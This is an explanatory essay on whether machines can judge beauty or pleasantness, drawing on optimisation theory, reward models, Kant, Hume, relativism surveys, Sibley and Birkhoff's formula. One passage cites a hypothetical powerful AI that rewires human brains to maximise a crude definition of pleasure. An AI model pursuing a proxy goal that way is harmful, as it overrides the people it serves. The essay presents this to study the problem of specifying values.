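# Can machines decide what is beautiful or pleasant? Subjective values and the limits of optimisation

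## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Many people believe that a computer cannot decide matters of personal taste, such as what is beautiful or pleasant to live with. They usually reason that computers work by optimisation, meaning that a program searches for whatever scores highest on some numerical measure, and that beauty and pleasure have no such measure. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued over versions of the claim that computers cannot decide such matters since about 1950. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "decide" means.

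Suppose Ines gives a computer system photographs of her bedroom and a catalogue of two hundred wallpaper patterns, and asks it for the most beautiful one. The system might predict which pattern she will like best. That is a claim about Ines, and she can test it by living with the wallpaper for a few weeks. The system might instead choose a pattern for her and order it. Choosing draws on prediction, but it also requires her permission and depends on how much the price matters, how bad a mistake would be, and whether a safe pattern she will quite like is better than a bold one she may love or hate. Or the system might judge, meaning that it looks at the patterns and finds one of them beautiful, as a friend might. Such a judgement is about the wallpaper, so the friend can make it while knowing that Ines will disagree.

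Some would object that a computer does none of these things, since people merely use it to decide. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, answered that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them, which comes from position and authority. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power. Similarly, a program may be good at picking wallpaper without being authorised to order it. Moor also distinguished a narrow sense of deciding, which is simply selecting a course of action (such as picking any card for a conjuror), from a broad sense that includes investigating and weighing the options. He thought computers already decided in the broad sense. He answered the objection that real decisions must be conscious by pointing out that people often choose food or clothes without knowing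 why. This reply works well for choosing but less well for judging, because an aesthetic judgement, as philosophers commonly use the term, rests on having experienced the thing.

Predicting Ines's reaction and judging beauty also have different tests of success. Betting on horses has what Moor called clear standards, where a record of right and wrong answers is enough to show how competent someone is and the bettor's reasons matter little. When standards are fuzzy, as in choosing a career, it is hard to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the reasons matter more. Predicting Ines's reaction is more like betting on horses, while judging beauty is more like choosing a career, if it has right answers at all.

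### The terms

Calling beauty *subjective* means that whether the wallpaper is beautiful to Ines depends on her responses, such as the pleasure she takes in looking at it, as well as on its colours and lines. *Pleasantness*, how good an experience feels to the person having it, is subjective in the same way, though Kant distinguished the agreeable from the beautiful. There are still facts about subjective matters, and other people can discover them, such as the fact that ochre makes Ines feel faintly ill, if it does. A *personal value* is something that matters to a particular person but may matter differently to others. For example, Ines may care greatly about waking up to something calm, while the next tenant may not care about it at all.

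A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. The preference Ines states, the one her choices show and the one she holds after reflection can all differ. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) points out that the standard formal notion treats a preference as a black box that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a choice. He describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so end up with two. An observer who recorded only their choices would conclude that they like having fewer treats. Sotala adds that wanting and liking depend on distinct neural processes, so Ines may crave a pattern in the shop but get little pleasure from it on the wall.

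An *objective function* gives each option a number, and *optimisation* is the search for the option with the highest number. With two hundred patterns, the search is trivial because a computer can score every pattern and pick the highest, so all the difficulty is in defining the function. A system that generates new patterns has many more options to search, so the search method also matters.

A *utility function* is an objective function meant to represent someone's preferences, so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when Ines prefers A to B. For a finite catalogue, such a function exists if her preferences are complete (she can rank any two patterns, or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Completeness may not hold, since two options may be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, a relation the philosopher Ruth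 Chang calls parity. For gambles, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger theorem, which adds two conditions. Continuity requires that, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles leaves their order unchanged. A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average, or expected, value of some utility function.

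Ines has no such function written down. Developers therefore often train a *reward model*, which learns from human ratings or comparisons to score outputs. Commonly, raters pick the option they prefer from each pair, and the developers adjust the model until its scores r fit those choices. The developers take the probability that a rater picks A over B to be 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is one half when the scores are equal and close to 1 when A scores much higher. Unless the comparisons came from Ines, the scores reflect other people's taste.

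A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the thing of value. The number of seconds Ines spends looking at a pattern and the output of a reward model are both proxies for how much she likes it. Looking time is a flawed proxy because people also stare at things they find ugly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns more generally that even when a proxy is almost right, the outcome that scores highest on it may be disastrous by the true standard.

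### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms the popular belief becomes an argument:

1. Whether a thing is beautiful or pleasant to someone depends on that person's responses.
2. A machine decides by optimising an objective function.
3. Nobody can write, and no machine can learn, a function that captures those responses well enough to optimise.
4. Even a correct function would only predict a judgement, and predicting is not judging.
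5. So a machine cannot make such decisions.

The conclusion relies on the ambiguity in "decide". If premises 2 and 3 are both true, a machine will choose badly for Ines, and perhaps predict badly too. Premise 4 is only about judging. Someone who accepts premise 4 but rejects premise 3 should expect the machine to pick excellent wallpaper without finding any of it beautiful, and Ines may be content with that.

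Premises 1 and 4 are also in some tension. Prewitt (2024) defends premise 4 in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*. He argues that asking whether a thing has features people associate with beauty is different from asking whether it is beautiful, and that an algorithm that predicts what people will call beautiful evades the second question, just as a Politburo ruling on beauty would. But Prewitt also holds that the art people like is not necessarily good. On his view, a correct prediction of people's responses can still be wrong about beauty, because the responses can be mistaken. A strong version of premise 1 rules this out. If Ines's responses settle what is beautiful to her, then a correct prediction of them is also correct about what is beautiful to her. Premise 4 is then reduced to the narrower claim that the system got the right answer without judging.

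### Earlier versions of the argument

The mathematician Alan Turing addressed an early version of this argument in his defence of machine intelligence. Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including be beautiful, have a sense of humour, fall in love and enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought that such claims came mostly from unconscious generalisation. People had seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly and narrow in purpose, and concluded that machines had to be that way. He wrote that a machine might possibly be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, "but any attempt to make one do so would be idiotic". He granted that this inability mattered indirectly, because it would contribute to others, such as a machine's difficulty in being friendly with a person in the way that people are with each other. He also suspected that many items on the list were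 disguised forms of the argument from consciousness, and premise 4 is open to the same suspicion.

Turing's treatment of rules bears on premise 3. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, but this does not show that people obey no "laws of behaviour", his term for regularities such as a man squeaking when pinched. So Ines may be unable to state a rule for her taste and still respond to wallpaper in a regular way that a machine could learn from examples. Turing also gave an example that supports the other side. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. The program followed a law, but observing its replies would not reveal that law. Experiments are therefore needed to find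 out whether human taste is learnable.

People most readily cite Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, for the view that machines cannot make human choices. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of that name, describes his central contrast between deciding, a computation that someone can eventually program, and choosing, the product of judgement, which takes in emotions and other things outside mathematics. His "choosing" is closer to what this report calls judging than to selecting a product, such as wallpaper, for someone else. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) describes his contrast as one between a calculation that yields a binary decision and a judgement that yields a moral choice.

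Yet Weizenbaum did not hold conclusion 5. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes him as granting that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, sometimes even correct ones, though "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argued that nobody ought to give them such tasks. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of Weizenbaum's book, quotes his more general claim that one can state the limits of computers only in terms of "oughts", and that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them work that demands wisdom. In Moor's terms, this is an argument about authority. It does not show that wallpaper predictions will be poor, and better predictions would not answer it.

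Premise 3 has a closer precedent in work on the dangers of very powerful AI. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) asks what would happen if an enormously powerful machine literally pursued a simple account of human good. Suppose its goal is human pleasure, which its programmers define using the neuroscience of the time as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. The machine could then alter everyone's brain until all sensations carried the maximum gloss, or until one easily supplied experience did, such as lying motionless on the ground. Most people recoil from that world, which Muehlhauser and Helm take as evidence that people value things other than pleasure. They conclude that human values are complex and hard to specify. This is weaker than premise 3, which says the task is impossible, and they recommend theories built on what people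 would want under ideal conditions as a promising way forward. The example is also horrifying largely because the machine is so powerful, whereas a shopping assistant with a bad definition of pleasantness would only furnish a bedroom badly.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020) make the most direct argument against measuring value with a single number in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, a memo about fairness in algorithms. They argue that real people do not satisfy the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, using a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. A person first chooses between $1 billion for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 billion, a 10% chance of $2 billion and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 billion and a 10% chance of $2 billion. Almost everyone takes the certain billion in the first choice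 and the 10% chance of $2 billion in the second. Let v₀, v₁ and v₂ be the worth to that person of nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion. If the person maximises expected value, the first choice requires 0.11v₁ > 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀ and the second requires 0.11v₁ < 0.10v₂ + 0.01v₀, which no three numbers can satisfy together.

The Allais puzzle concerns choices between lotteries, so it doesn't affect how Ines ranks patterns she can see. It matters only when the system chooses for her under uncertainty, between the safe pattern and the bold one. Another of the memo's examples is more relevant to her ranking. A person may prefer Princeton to Stanford, Stanford to Yale and Yale to Princeton, because each preference follows the majority of several criteria and the majority is a different one each time. Suppose Ines ranks three wallpapers A, B, C for colour; B, C, A for pattern; and C, A, B for restfulness.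 If she goes by two criteria out of three, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function can represent preferences that form a cycle.

The memo's conclusion is still more modest than premise 3. Kloumann and Tygert oppose relying on one number alone, but they allow for several numbers side by side and accept that a single objective may be enough for a simple problem, such as running a robot vacuum. Much of their case concerns conflicts among many people. Choosing wallpaper for one bedroom hardly raises such conflicts, and seems to fall somewhere between vacuuming a floor and running a fair society.

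### Does a machine decide by optimising?

Premise 2 has respectable support. Gabriel describes artificial intelligence as the design of agents that make decisions "to maximise the chances of achieving a goal". In reinforcement learning, the approach he concentrates on, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Moor's main example of a computer that decides, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, also fits the premise. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a learned objective function, a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board and whose weights the program adjusted as it played.

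But Moor's other example, MYCIN, does not fit. This 1970s program advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs using over 200 rules, each giving a conclusion or action to follow when certain conditions were met. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Applying such rules differs from scoring every possible treatment and taking the top one. A wallpaper program could work the same way, with rules against cold greys in north-facing rooms and large repeats on small walls. Kloumann and Tygert themselves suggest boundaries and prohibitions as an alternative to optimising, and a machine can follow those.

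Current language models, the systems that Ines would most likely ask, are a more important exception. Developers do use optimisation to make them. They adjust a model's internal parameters to reduce its error in predicting the next word of a text, then commonly train it further towards answers that a reward model scores highly. But that training is over by the time Ines types her question. The model then computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It need not score the two hundred patterns for beauty. Even if it is set to always take the most likely word, it maximises only the probability of that word. Turing imagined something similar in 1950. A digital computer, asked for the value of π while imitating a less exact machine, could pick among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of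 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. It would give a sensible answer without maximising anything. Some systems do optimise when answering, for instance by drafting many replies and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. So premise 2 is true of some machines but not all.

One could defend it by defining "optimise" more broadly, but the rest of the argument would then fail. Kloumann and Tygert note that anything at all maximises the function that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else, though they add that such a function is not optimisable in any useful sense. Premise 3 concerns functions that somebody must write or learn beforehand, and nobody needs to have this one beforehand.

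A better repair is to say that a machine's decisions come from a process that optimised something during training. That is true of language models, and it preserves part of premise 3. If the raters behind a reward model favoured beige, the language model will probably suggest beige to Ines often. But the function has to meet a lower standard, because a scoring rule that goes badly wrong at its extreme may still, as a training signal, push a model towards sensible suggestions. The standard is also lower for machines built to stop short of the maximum. Gabriel mentions satisficing, which aims only at enough of a good, and "quantilizers", a design that may leave an agent indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. Ines might be happy with any of the ten best papers, and a function can identify those ten without being able to identify the best one.

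Premise 4 does not depend on premise 2. One can object to a model that draws its words from patterns in human writing, just as one can to any maximiser, that it can predict for Ines what people would say about the wallpaper but has not itself found the wallpaper beautiful.

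## In what sense beauty and pleasantness are subjective

Premise 1 is that whether a thing is beautiful or pleasant to someone depends on that person's responses. This is hard to dispute for pleasantness but less clear for beauty, which people often talk about as if it were a property of the object itself. Philosophers disagree about how far beauty depends on the person looking, and the answer affects what a machine would have to get right.

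### Kant on wine and beauty

Immanuel Kant, in the *Analytic of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment* (1790), distinguished judging something agreeable from judging it beautiful, though both judgements rest on pleasure. Someone who says that sparkling wine from the Canary Islands is agreeable will happily accept the correction that it is agreeable to him. The same applies to what people see and hear. One person finds the colour violet gentle and another finds it lifeless, and Kant thought it would be folly to call either of them incorrect. But he found it ridiculous to say that a building or a poem is "beautiful for me", because someone who calls it beautiful speaks for everyone and thinks that others ought to agree.

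Kant means this "ought" as a demand for agreement, not merely an expectation based on past agreement. If ninety-five people in a hundred enjoyed a certain wallpaper, that would show only that it is widely agreeable. Kant compares this with a host who knows how to please all his guests by following general rules drawn from experience. Such rules can have exceptions, whereas a claim that something is beautiful is meant to hold for everyone.

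Kant then had to explain how a mere feeling could justify such a demand. He started from the idea that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that it does not depend on wanting the thing. A man asked whether a palace is beautiful may reply that he despises the vanity of the rich, or that he would be content with a comfortable hut. Neither reply answers the question, which is whether he takes pleasure in simply contemplating the palace. If his pleasure does not depend on his own wants, he can find no private reason for it, so he supposes it comes from something he shares with everyone. Kant thought this shared source was a "free play" between imagination and understanding, the mental powers people need to know anything.

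Nick Zangwill, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), calls Kant's theory of free play highly controversial and not particularly plausible, but he thinks Kant was right about the problem it was meant to solve. A judgement of beauty rests on pleasure, as liking a wine does, yet it can apparently be correct or incorrect, as a judgement about the external world can.

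So Kant would accept only part of premise 1. He agreed that beauty is nothing without relation to someone's feeling, but he would have objected to the phrase "beautiful to someone". He might also have said that Ines is not asking about beauty. She wants something to own and wake up to, so she is not disinterested, and a liking for violet is one of his examples of the agreeable. A machine that finds her a wallpaper she enjoys living with would have succeeded only in finding something agreeable, which may be all she wanted.

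### Hume's good judges

Some thirty years earlier, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume had tried to find such a standard without giving up the idea that beauty lies in the mind. He began with the view that all sentiments, or feelings of liking and disliking, are right. On this view, a sentiment cannot be false because, unlike a belief, it is not about anything beyond itself. Hume noticed that people who accept this in general apply it only when the works being compared are close in quality. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, as equal to John Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as the mountain on Tenerife.

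Hume resolved this by comparing beauty with flavour and colour. A man with a fever does not trust his palate, and a man with jaundice should not judge colours. People call the colour a healthy eye sees in daylight a thing's true colour, even if they believe that colours exist only in the senses. Similarly, Hume thought that some qualities of objects are naturally suited to please people, and that someone who fails to enjoy them may be unwell, distracted, prejudiced or out of practice.

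Hume illustrated one of the abilities involved, which he called delicacy, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. He added that the kinsmen would have had the better palates even if nobody had emptied the barrel, but this would have been harder to prove.

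Delicacy is one of five marks of a good judge listed in Searle's (2017) synopsis of Hume's essay, along with strong sense, practice, comparison and absence of prejudice. A good judge of wallpaper would think clearly, notice small differences, have looked at many patterns, be able to rank a pattern against others, and judge it fairly even if a rival designed it. Practice also includes looking at the same thing several times, because Hume thought that a "flutter or hurry of thought" at first look obscures how one really feels. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of people with all five marks.

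Philosophers call accounts of this kind response-dependent. Watkins and Shelley (2012) explain that these accounts treat a thing's aesthetic value as nothing more than its tendency to produce a certain response in a certain audience under the right conditions. Hume's account is response-dependent, but it doesn't make all responses equally good, because it specifies the audience and the conditions. If Ines glances at a pattern under harsh shop lights and finds it dull, her feeling is real, but it is weak evidence of how good the pattern is.

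Hume's account could be circular, since the obvious way to identify good judges is to see whether they admire beautiful things. The key in the barrel shows how he can avoid this. Someone can test whether a judge notices faint ingredients, or has seen many patterns, without first deciding which patterns are beautiful. It is harder to see how to test for strong sense.

Hume's standard may also be of limited use for choosing a bedroom wallpaper. Suppose that all the best judges admire a dense Victorian pattern, but Ines still finds it oppressive after a month. Hume could say that she lacks practice and might come to enjoy it. But he also accepted that some differences in taste come from temperament, or from the customs of one's age and country, and that nobody is to blame for them. For example, a young man may prefer Ovid and an older one Tacitus. If Ines differs from the judges in this way,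 a machine that follows them will give her a wallpaper she dislikes, and she won't be wrong to dislike it.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Suppose Ines says that a striped wallpaper is lovely, and her friend Tom, who has looked just as carefully, says that it isn't. They seem to disagree, but neither seems to be mistaken. The philosopher Max Kölbel calls this faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. On ordinary assumptions this cannot happen, because if the claim is true then Tom believes something false, and if it is false then Ines does.

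The simplest solution is to say that "lovely" means "lovely to me". Cova and Pain, in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* (2012), describe a relativist who takes "the Arc de Triomphe is beautiful" to mean that it is beautiful by standards that apply to the speaker. They compare this to saying that a shop is on the left, which makes sense only in relation to a particular person. Two people facing each other can give opposite answers about the shop and both be right. This solution means that neither speaker is at fault, but it also means that they don't disagree. Tom's "No, it isn't" would be as odd as replying to "I'm hungry" with "No, I'm not".

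Kölbel, the linguist Peter Lasersohn and the philosopher John MacFarlane all try to keep the disagreement by making truth relative. On Lasersohn's account, Ines asserts and Tom denies the same claim, but that claim is true or false only relative to a judge, meaning a person whose taste settles the matter. Many theories of meaning already treat a sentence such as "Ines is asleep" as true at some times and false at others, and Lasersohn adds the judge as one more thing to specify. We can write this as a function, lovely(x, j), which gives "true" or "false" for a pattern x and a judge j, so that lovely(stripes, Ines) is true and lovely(stripes, Tom) is false. Ines and Tom disagree because she accepts the claim that he rejects, but neither is at fault because each accepts what is true relative to his or her own taste.

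In MacFarlane's version, the claim's truth depends instead on the taste of whoever is assessing it, who need not be the person who made it. If Ines loved stripes at twenty but can't bear them at forty, she should now say that her earlier claim was false and take it back, even though it fitted her taste at the time.

Ines and Tom can still have reasons to argue after each realises that the other's claim is true by the other's taste. The philosopher Timothy Sundell, quoted in *Is Gastronomy a Medium for Artistic Expression?* (Bordonaba-Plou, 2025), says that people care how similar their tastes are and often want to reduce the differences. If Ines and Tom share the bedroom, they also have a practical reason, because they can only put up one wallpaper.

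Lasersohn also allows speakers to adopt someone else's taste, as a man buying cat food might when he asks for the tasty one. A machine could do the same. When it tells Ines that the stripes are lovely, it can take Ines as the judge, and it will be right if she finds them lovely. It needs no taste of its own for this, though it would need one to call the stripes lovely the way Tom would.

### Beauty as a property that pleasure detects

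A realist about beauty holds that the wallpaper's beauty doesn't depend on what anyone feels about it, and that people detect this beauty through pleasure. Zangwill explains that, on this view, pleasure represents the thing as beautiful, so the feeling can be accurate or inaccurate. The philosopher Vid Simoniti describes a realist view of cuteness, on which a creature has cuteness as fully as it has mass, and people's responses track it. He also notes that philosophers have mostly dismissed this kind of realism and asked instead whether aesthetic judgements can be correct without it.

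Another position lies between realism and the view that beauty is only in the mind. Lord describes the philosopher Landmann-Kalischer's theory that beauty, like colour on some accounts, is a disposition to produce a reaction, in this case pleasure. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry, because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, a wallpaper would be beautiful even in a locked room if it would please people who saw it. Beauty then depends on people's responses but is still a feature of the wallpaper, so it can be subjective without being just a passing feeling.

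Realism would create a practical problem for anyone building a machine to find beautiful things, because every known way of checking for beauty relies in the end on how people respond. The maker of a thermometer, by contrast, can check it against freezing and boiling water. Developers would have to train the machine on people's responses even if they considered them imperfect evidence of beauty. If most people in the training data loved a pattern that was not beautiful, the machine would learn to repeat their mistake, and testing it on more people like them would not expose the error.

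### Do people think that others ought to agree?

Kant and many realists start from the claim that people ordinarily treat judgements of beauty as correct or incorrect. Zangwill argues that realism best explains this practice. Cova and Pain tested whether people do think this way.

Thirty people in Paris were given fifteen short stories about two friends from different cultures, Agathe and Ulrich. In one story, the friends hear a nightingale, and Agathe calls its singing beautiful while Ulrich says it is definitely not. Participants could answer that one friend is right and the other is not, that both are right, that both are wrong, or that it makes no sense to speak of correctness. Nine stories concerned beauty in art, nature or people. For comparison, three concerned facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and three concerned plain likes and dislikes, such as whether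 pasta with ketchup is good.

Participants scored a point each time they answered that only one friend was right, so each had a score from 0 to 3 for each type of story. The average scores for beauty were all below 1.5 and did not differ significantly from those for ketchup and the like. All of them were significantly lower than the scores for facts. A second experiment, with thirty other people and the word "ugly", gave the same result. In a third, twenty people each thought of a work of art that they found beautiful and imagined meeting someone who disagreed. Only two (10%) said that one person would be right and the other wrong.

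Eighty Parisian students are a weak basis for claims about people in general, so Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, put a similar question to 2,392 people in 19 countries. Only 7% said that just one person would be correct, while 41% said that both would be and 52% that neither would, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness. The share who said that just one would be correct ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22.0% in South and Southeast Asia, but this was the least popular answer in every region. Philosophers seem to think differently. In a separate survey that Cova and colleagues cite, 41.0% of them called aesthetic value objective and 34.5% called it subjective. However, that question was about value itself, and some philosophers who answered "objective" may hold a view like Hume's.

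The result fits poorly with Kant's view, but it doesn't clearly favour judge-dependence either. Lasersohn's account would suggest the answer "both are correct", while "neither" fits better with expressivism, the view that calling something beautiful expresses a feeling, as "wow" does, and makes no claim that could be true. In East Asia, 54.0% chose "both", while in South America, 68.8% chose "neither".

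Zangwill replied in a later version of his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that ticking a box about correctness does not reveal how people think. Some beginners in moral philosophy, for example, insist that no moral view is more correct than any other, and then condemn anyone who disagrees. Similarly, he says, people who claim that taste is entirely relative still make confident judgements about music and household objects. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues make a similar objection in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, arguing that the puzzle was always that people say there is no disputing about taste and then dispute about it, and that the surveys measured only what people say. They add that people use "beautiful" loosely, as in "a beautiful day", so participants may have been thinking of what Kant called the agreeable. Some of the later experiments in the 2019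 paper, which used different wording, found more people saying that only one side is correct.

These are good reasons to doubt that the surveys refute Kant, but the behaviour his defenders point to is not strong evidence for him either. Cova and Pain note that someone can choose a painting for his room because he finds it the most beautiful, without thinking that anyone who preferred another would be wrong. Ines's situation is very similar. They also point out that people can have a reason to argue even if there is no correct answer. Explaining a pun to a friend who missed it may make him laugh, and explaining a painting may help him enjoy it.

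Bordonaba-Plou argues against a sharp line between aesthetic judgements and personal preferences. Some philosophers distinguish "high-pressure" words such as "beautiful", which push the listener to agree or defend another view, from "low-pressure" words such as "tasty". But in an online argument that Bordonaba-Plou examines, about whether celery is better than rutabaga, neither person backs down when they find that their tastes differ. Both talk about the vegetables rather than their own reactions, without adding "to me" or "in my opinion". He concludes that the pressure to agree depends more on the context and the speakers' aims than on whether they are discussing food or art.

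A single exchange full of jokes and insults cannot show how often people treat food this way, but it weakens the argument from behaviour to realism. If arguing about paintings shows that people believe in facts about beauty, then arguing about celery should show that they believe in facts about which vegetable is best, and few realists would want to claim that.

### What a machine could aim at

A machine that chooses wallpaper could aim at Ines's response, at the response of good judges, or at a fact about the wallpaper for which people's responses are only evidence. Its builders need to know which, because the best choice may differ. Suppose that Ines adores a pattern of cartoon cats that every experienced designer finds crude. The machine should recommend the cats if its aim is to match her response, but not if its aim is to match the verdict of Hume's judges. A realist might think that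 Ines and the designers are all mistaken, and would have to explain how the machine could find that out.

The more subjective beauty is, the easier it is to check a machine's answers, contrary to the assumption behind the popular argument that subjectivity leaves a machine nothing to get right. Even if all sentiments are right, as in the view that Hume began with, there is still a fact about which sentiment Ines has when she looks at the cats. A prediction can be checked against that fact without deciding whether she ought to feel that way. Checking a machine against Hume's standard would require finding good judges and hoping that they agree. If realism is true, nobody could ever be sure that the machine was right, however many people it pleased.

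Kant's account of beauty is the hardest to turn into a target for optimisation. He thought that no rule could compel anyone to find a thing beautiful, and that demanding that others agree is different from expecting that they will. A machine that correctly predicted everyone's pleasure would therefore not have justified a demand that they agree. This supports premise 4, that predicting is not judging, but it doesn't rule out a machine predicting what Ines will find agreeable. Kant thought hosts could do this for their guests by following rules drawn from experience.

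A subjective value can still be formalised if the objective function takes into account the person as well as the object. Instead of a score u(x) for each pattern x, the machine needs a score u(x, j) for each pattern x and person j, just as Lasersohn's account adds a judge to the conditions for truth. Seasickness is also a subjective feeling. The same boat may make one passenger ill and leave another comfortable, but a passenger's earlier trips are still a useful guide to how she will feel on the next.

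Premise 3 may still be true. Ines's responses might be too erratic or change too quickly for any machine to learn, or they might not fit on a single scale. But none of this follows from premise 1.

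## Whether beauty can be defined by a rule or formula

Premise 3 is that nobody can write, and no machine can learn, a function that captures people's responses well enough to optimise. The oldest defence of this premise concerns whether anyone can write such a function. Many philosophers hold that no description in ordinary terms, such as colours, shapes and proportions, settles whether a thing is beautiful. If so, a programmer cannot define beauty for a machine in the way she can define a square. Some people have proposed formulas anyway, and psychologists have compared a few of them with what people prefer.

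### Kant and Sibley against rules of taste

Kant compared judging beauty with tasting food. A diner who is told, correctly, that they like every ingredient in a dish ignores this and tries the dish. Kant thought that people likewise judge beauty by looking for themselves, and that no principle would let them infer it from a description. A person who likes ferns, dark green, and gold might still dislike a wallpaper with gold ferns on a dark green background.

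Zangwill, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds a plausible explanation in Hume and Kant for why there are no such principles. People judge beauty by what they feel but judge shape by looking or measuring, and it would be surprising if a law connected judgements with such different bases. But some feelings do follow rough laws. For example, a hotter plate hurts more to touch, even though people judge the pain by feeling it and not by measuring the temperature.

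Sibley (1959) gave a more detailed argument in *Aesthetic Concepts*. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a painting is mostly pale blue and green and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to see that it is serene or lacks balance. Sibley called words such as "serene", "delicate", "graceful", "garish" and "lovely" aesthetic terms. By "taste" he meant an ability to notice things, not personal liking. Ines shows taste in this sense when she notices that a pattern is delicate, even if delicate patterns bore her.

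Sibley agreed that aesthetic terms apply because of ordinary features. A vase may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, and if nobody can say what makes it delicate, it is reasonable to keep looking for the reason. But he denied that such features ever serve as conditions for using the term. He argued this by comparing aesthetic terms with other words.

"Square" has necessary and sufficient conditions: four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has a looser, open-ended list of relevant features, which includes mastering facts, following instructions and solving chess problems. A person can be intelligent without some of these features, but each counts only in favour, so it would be absurd to call someone unintelligent because he plays chess well. If a person has enough of them, nobody who understands the word can deny that he is intelligent. "Contract" also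 has conditions of a sort. Fraud or duress can undo a contract, but when nothing of that kind is present, an offer and an acceptance may be enough to establish one.

No list of features such as colour and shape can settle whether something is delicate. Suppose Ines hears that a vase is pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled. These features are typical of delicate things, but also of insipid, anaemic or washed-out ones. However many such features she hears about, she can still wonder whether the vase is delicate. The same feature can also help one work and spoil another, as when regular metre and rhyme give one poem its power but make another monotonous.

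Sibley conceded that conditions can rule a term out. For example, a painting that consists only of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground cannot be garish. He mentioned a few cases where a rule seems to work, such as that the thinner of two glasses is the more delicate, other things being equal, but he considered these untypical. He did not think the difficulty came from a shortage of words or from complexity alone. Even if people had a name or a sample for every shade and curve, a slight change in the combination might change whether the term applies.

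Sibley then imagined a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from careful observation. Such a man "might frequently say the right things", but he could never be confident, because a small change in the object might upset his calculations. He would also have guessed that the object was delicate without seeing that it was. The objection about guessing belongs with premise 4. The objection about confidence is a claim about how often the man would be wrong, and Sibley gave no evidence for it.

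Sibley was writing about discernment, so his argument does not directly concern what Ines likes. The philosopher Arnold Isenberg had made a parallel claim about liking, that no purely descriptive statement about a work could lead anyone to say in advance that he would like the work better if the statement were true. Sibley called this "highly questionable". Ines, for example, may know that she will like a pattern less if it contains ochre.

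Many philosophers of art accept that there are no laws that derive beauty from ordinary features. Zangwill mentions Monroe Beardsley as a notable exception. Beardsley held that things are aesthetically excellent by being unified, intense or complex. But a programmer who adopted this principle would still need a rule for identifying intense patterns, and Zangwill thinks there is none.

### Birkhoff's formula

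The American mathematician George David Birkhoff believed that he had a formula for at least the formal side of art. In his 1933 book *Aesthetic Measure*, he described aesthetic experience as an effort followed by a reward. Looking at a complex object takes attention. The viewer then has a feeling of value that rewards the effort, and realises that the object has some harmony, symmetry or order. Birkhoff therefore defined aesthetic measure M as order divided by complexity:

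M = O/C

*Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) describes how Birkhoff scored polygons. Complexity, C, is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie. A six-pointed star has twelve edges, but they lie on only six lines, so its complexity is 6. Order, O, is a total of points: O = V + E + R + HV − F. The table shows the calculation of the aesthetic measure, M, for a square with horizontal sides and for a regular six-pointed star standing on one of its points.

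| Part of the score | How a polygon earns it | Square | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, vertical symmetry | 1 if the left half mirrors the right | 1 | 1 |
| E, equilibrium | 1 if it looks well balanced, otherwise 0 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| R, rotation | for shapes like these, half the number of turns that bring it back to its starting position, up to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| HV, fit with a grid | 2 if every edge is horizontal or vertical, 1 for some slanting grids | 2 | 1 |
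| F, faults | 1 or 2 for faults such as very small angles | 0 | 0 |
| Order O | V + E + R + HV − F | 6 | 6 |
| Complexity C | number of lines | 4 | 6 |
| Measure M | O/C | 1.5 | 1 |

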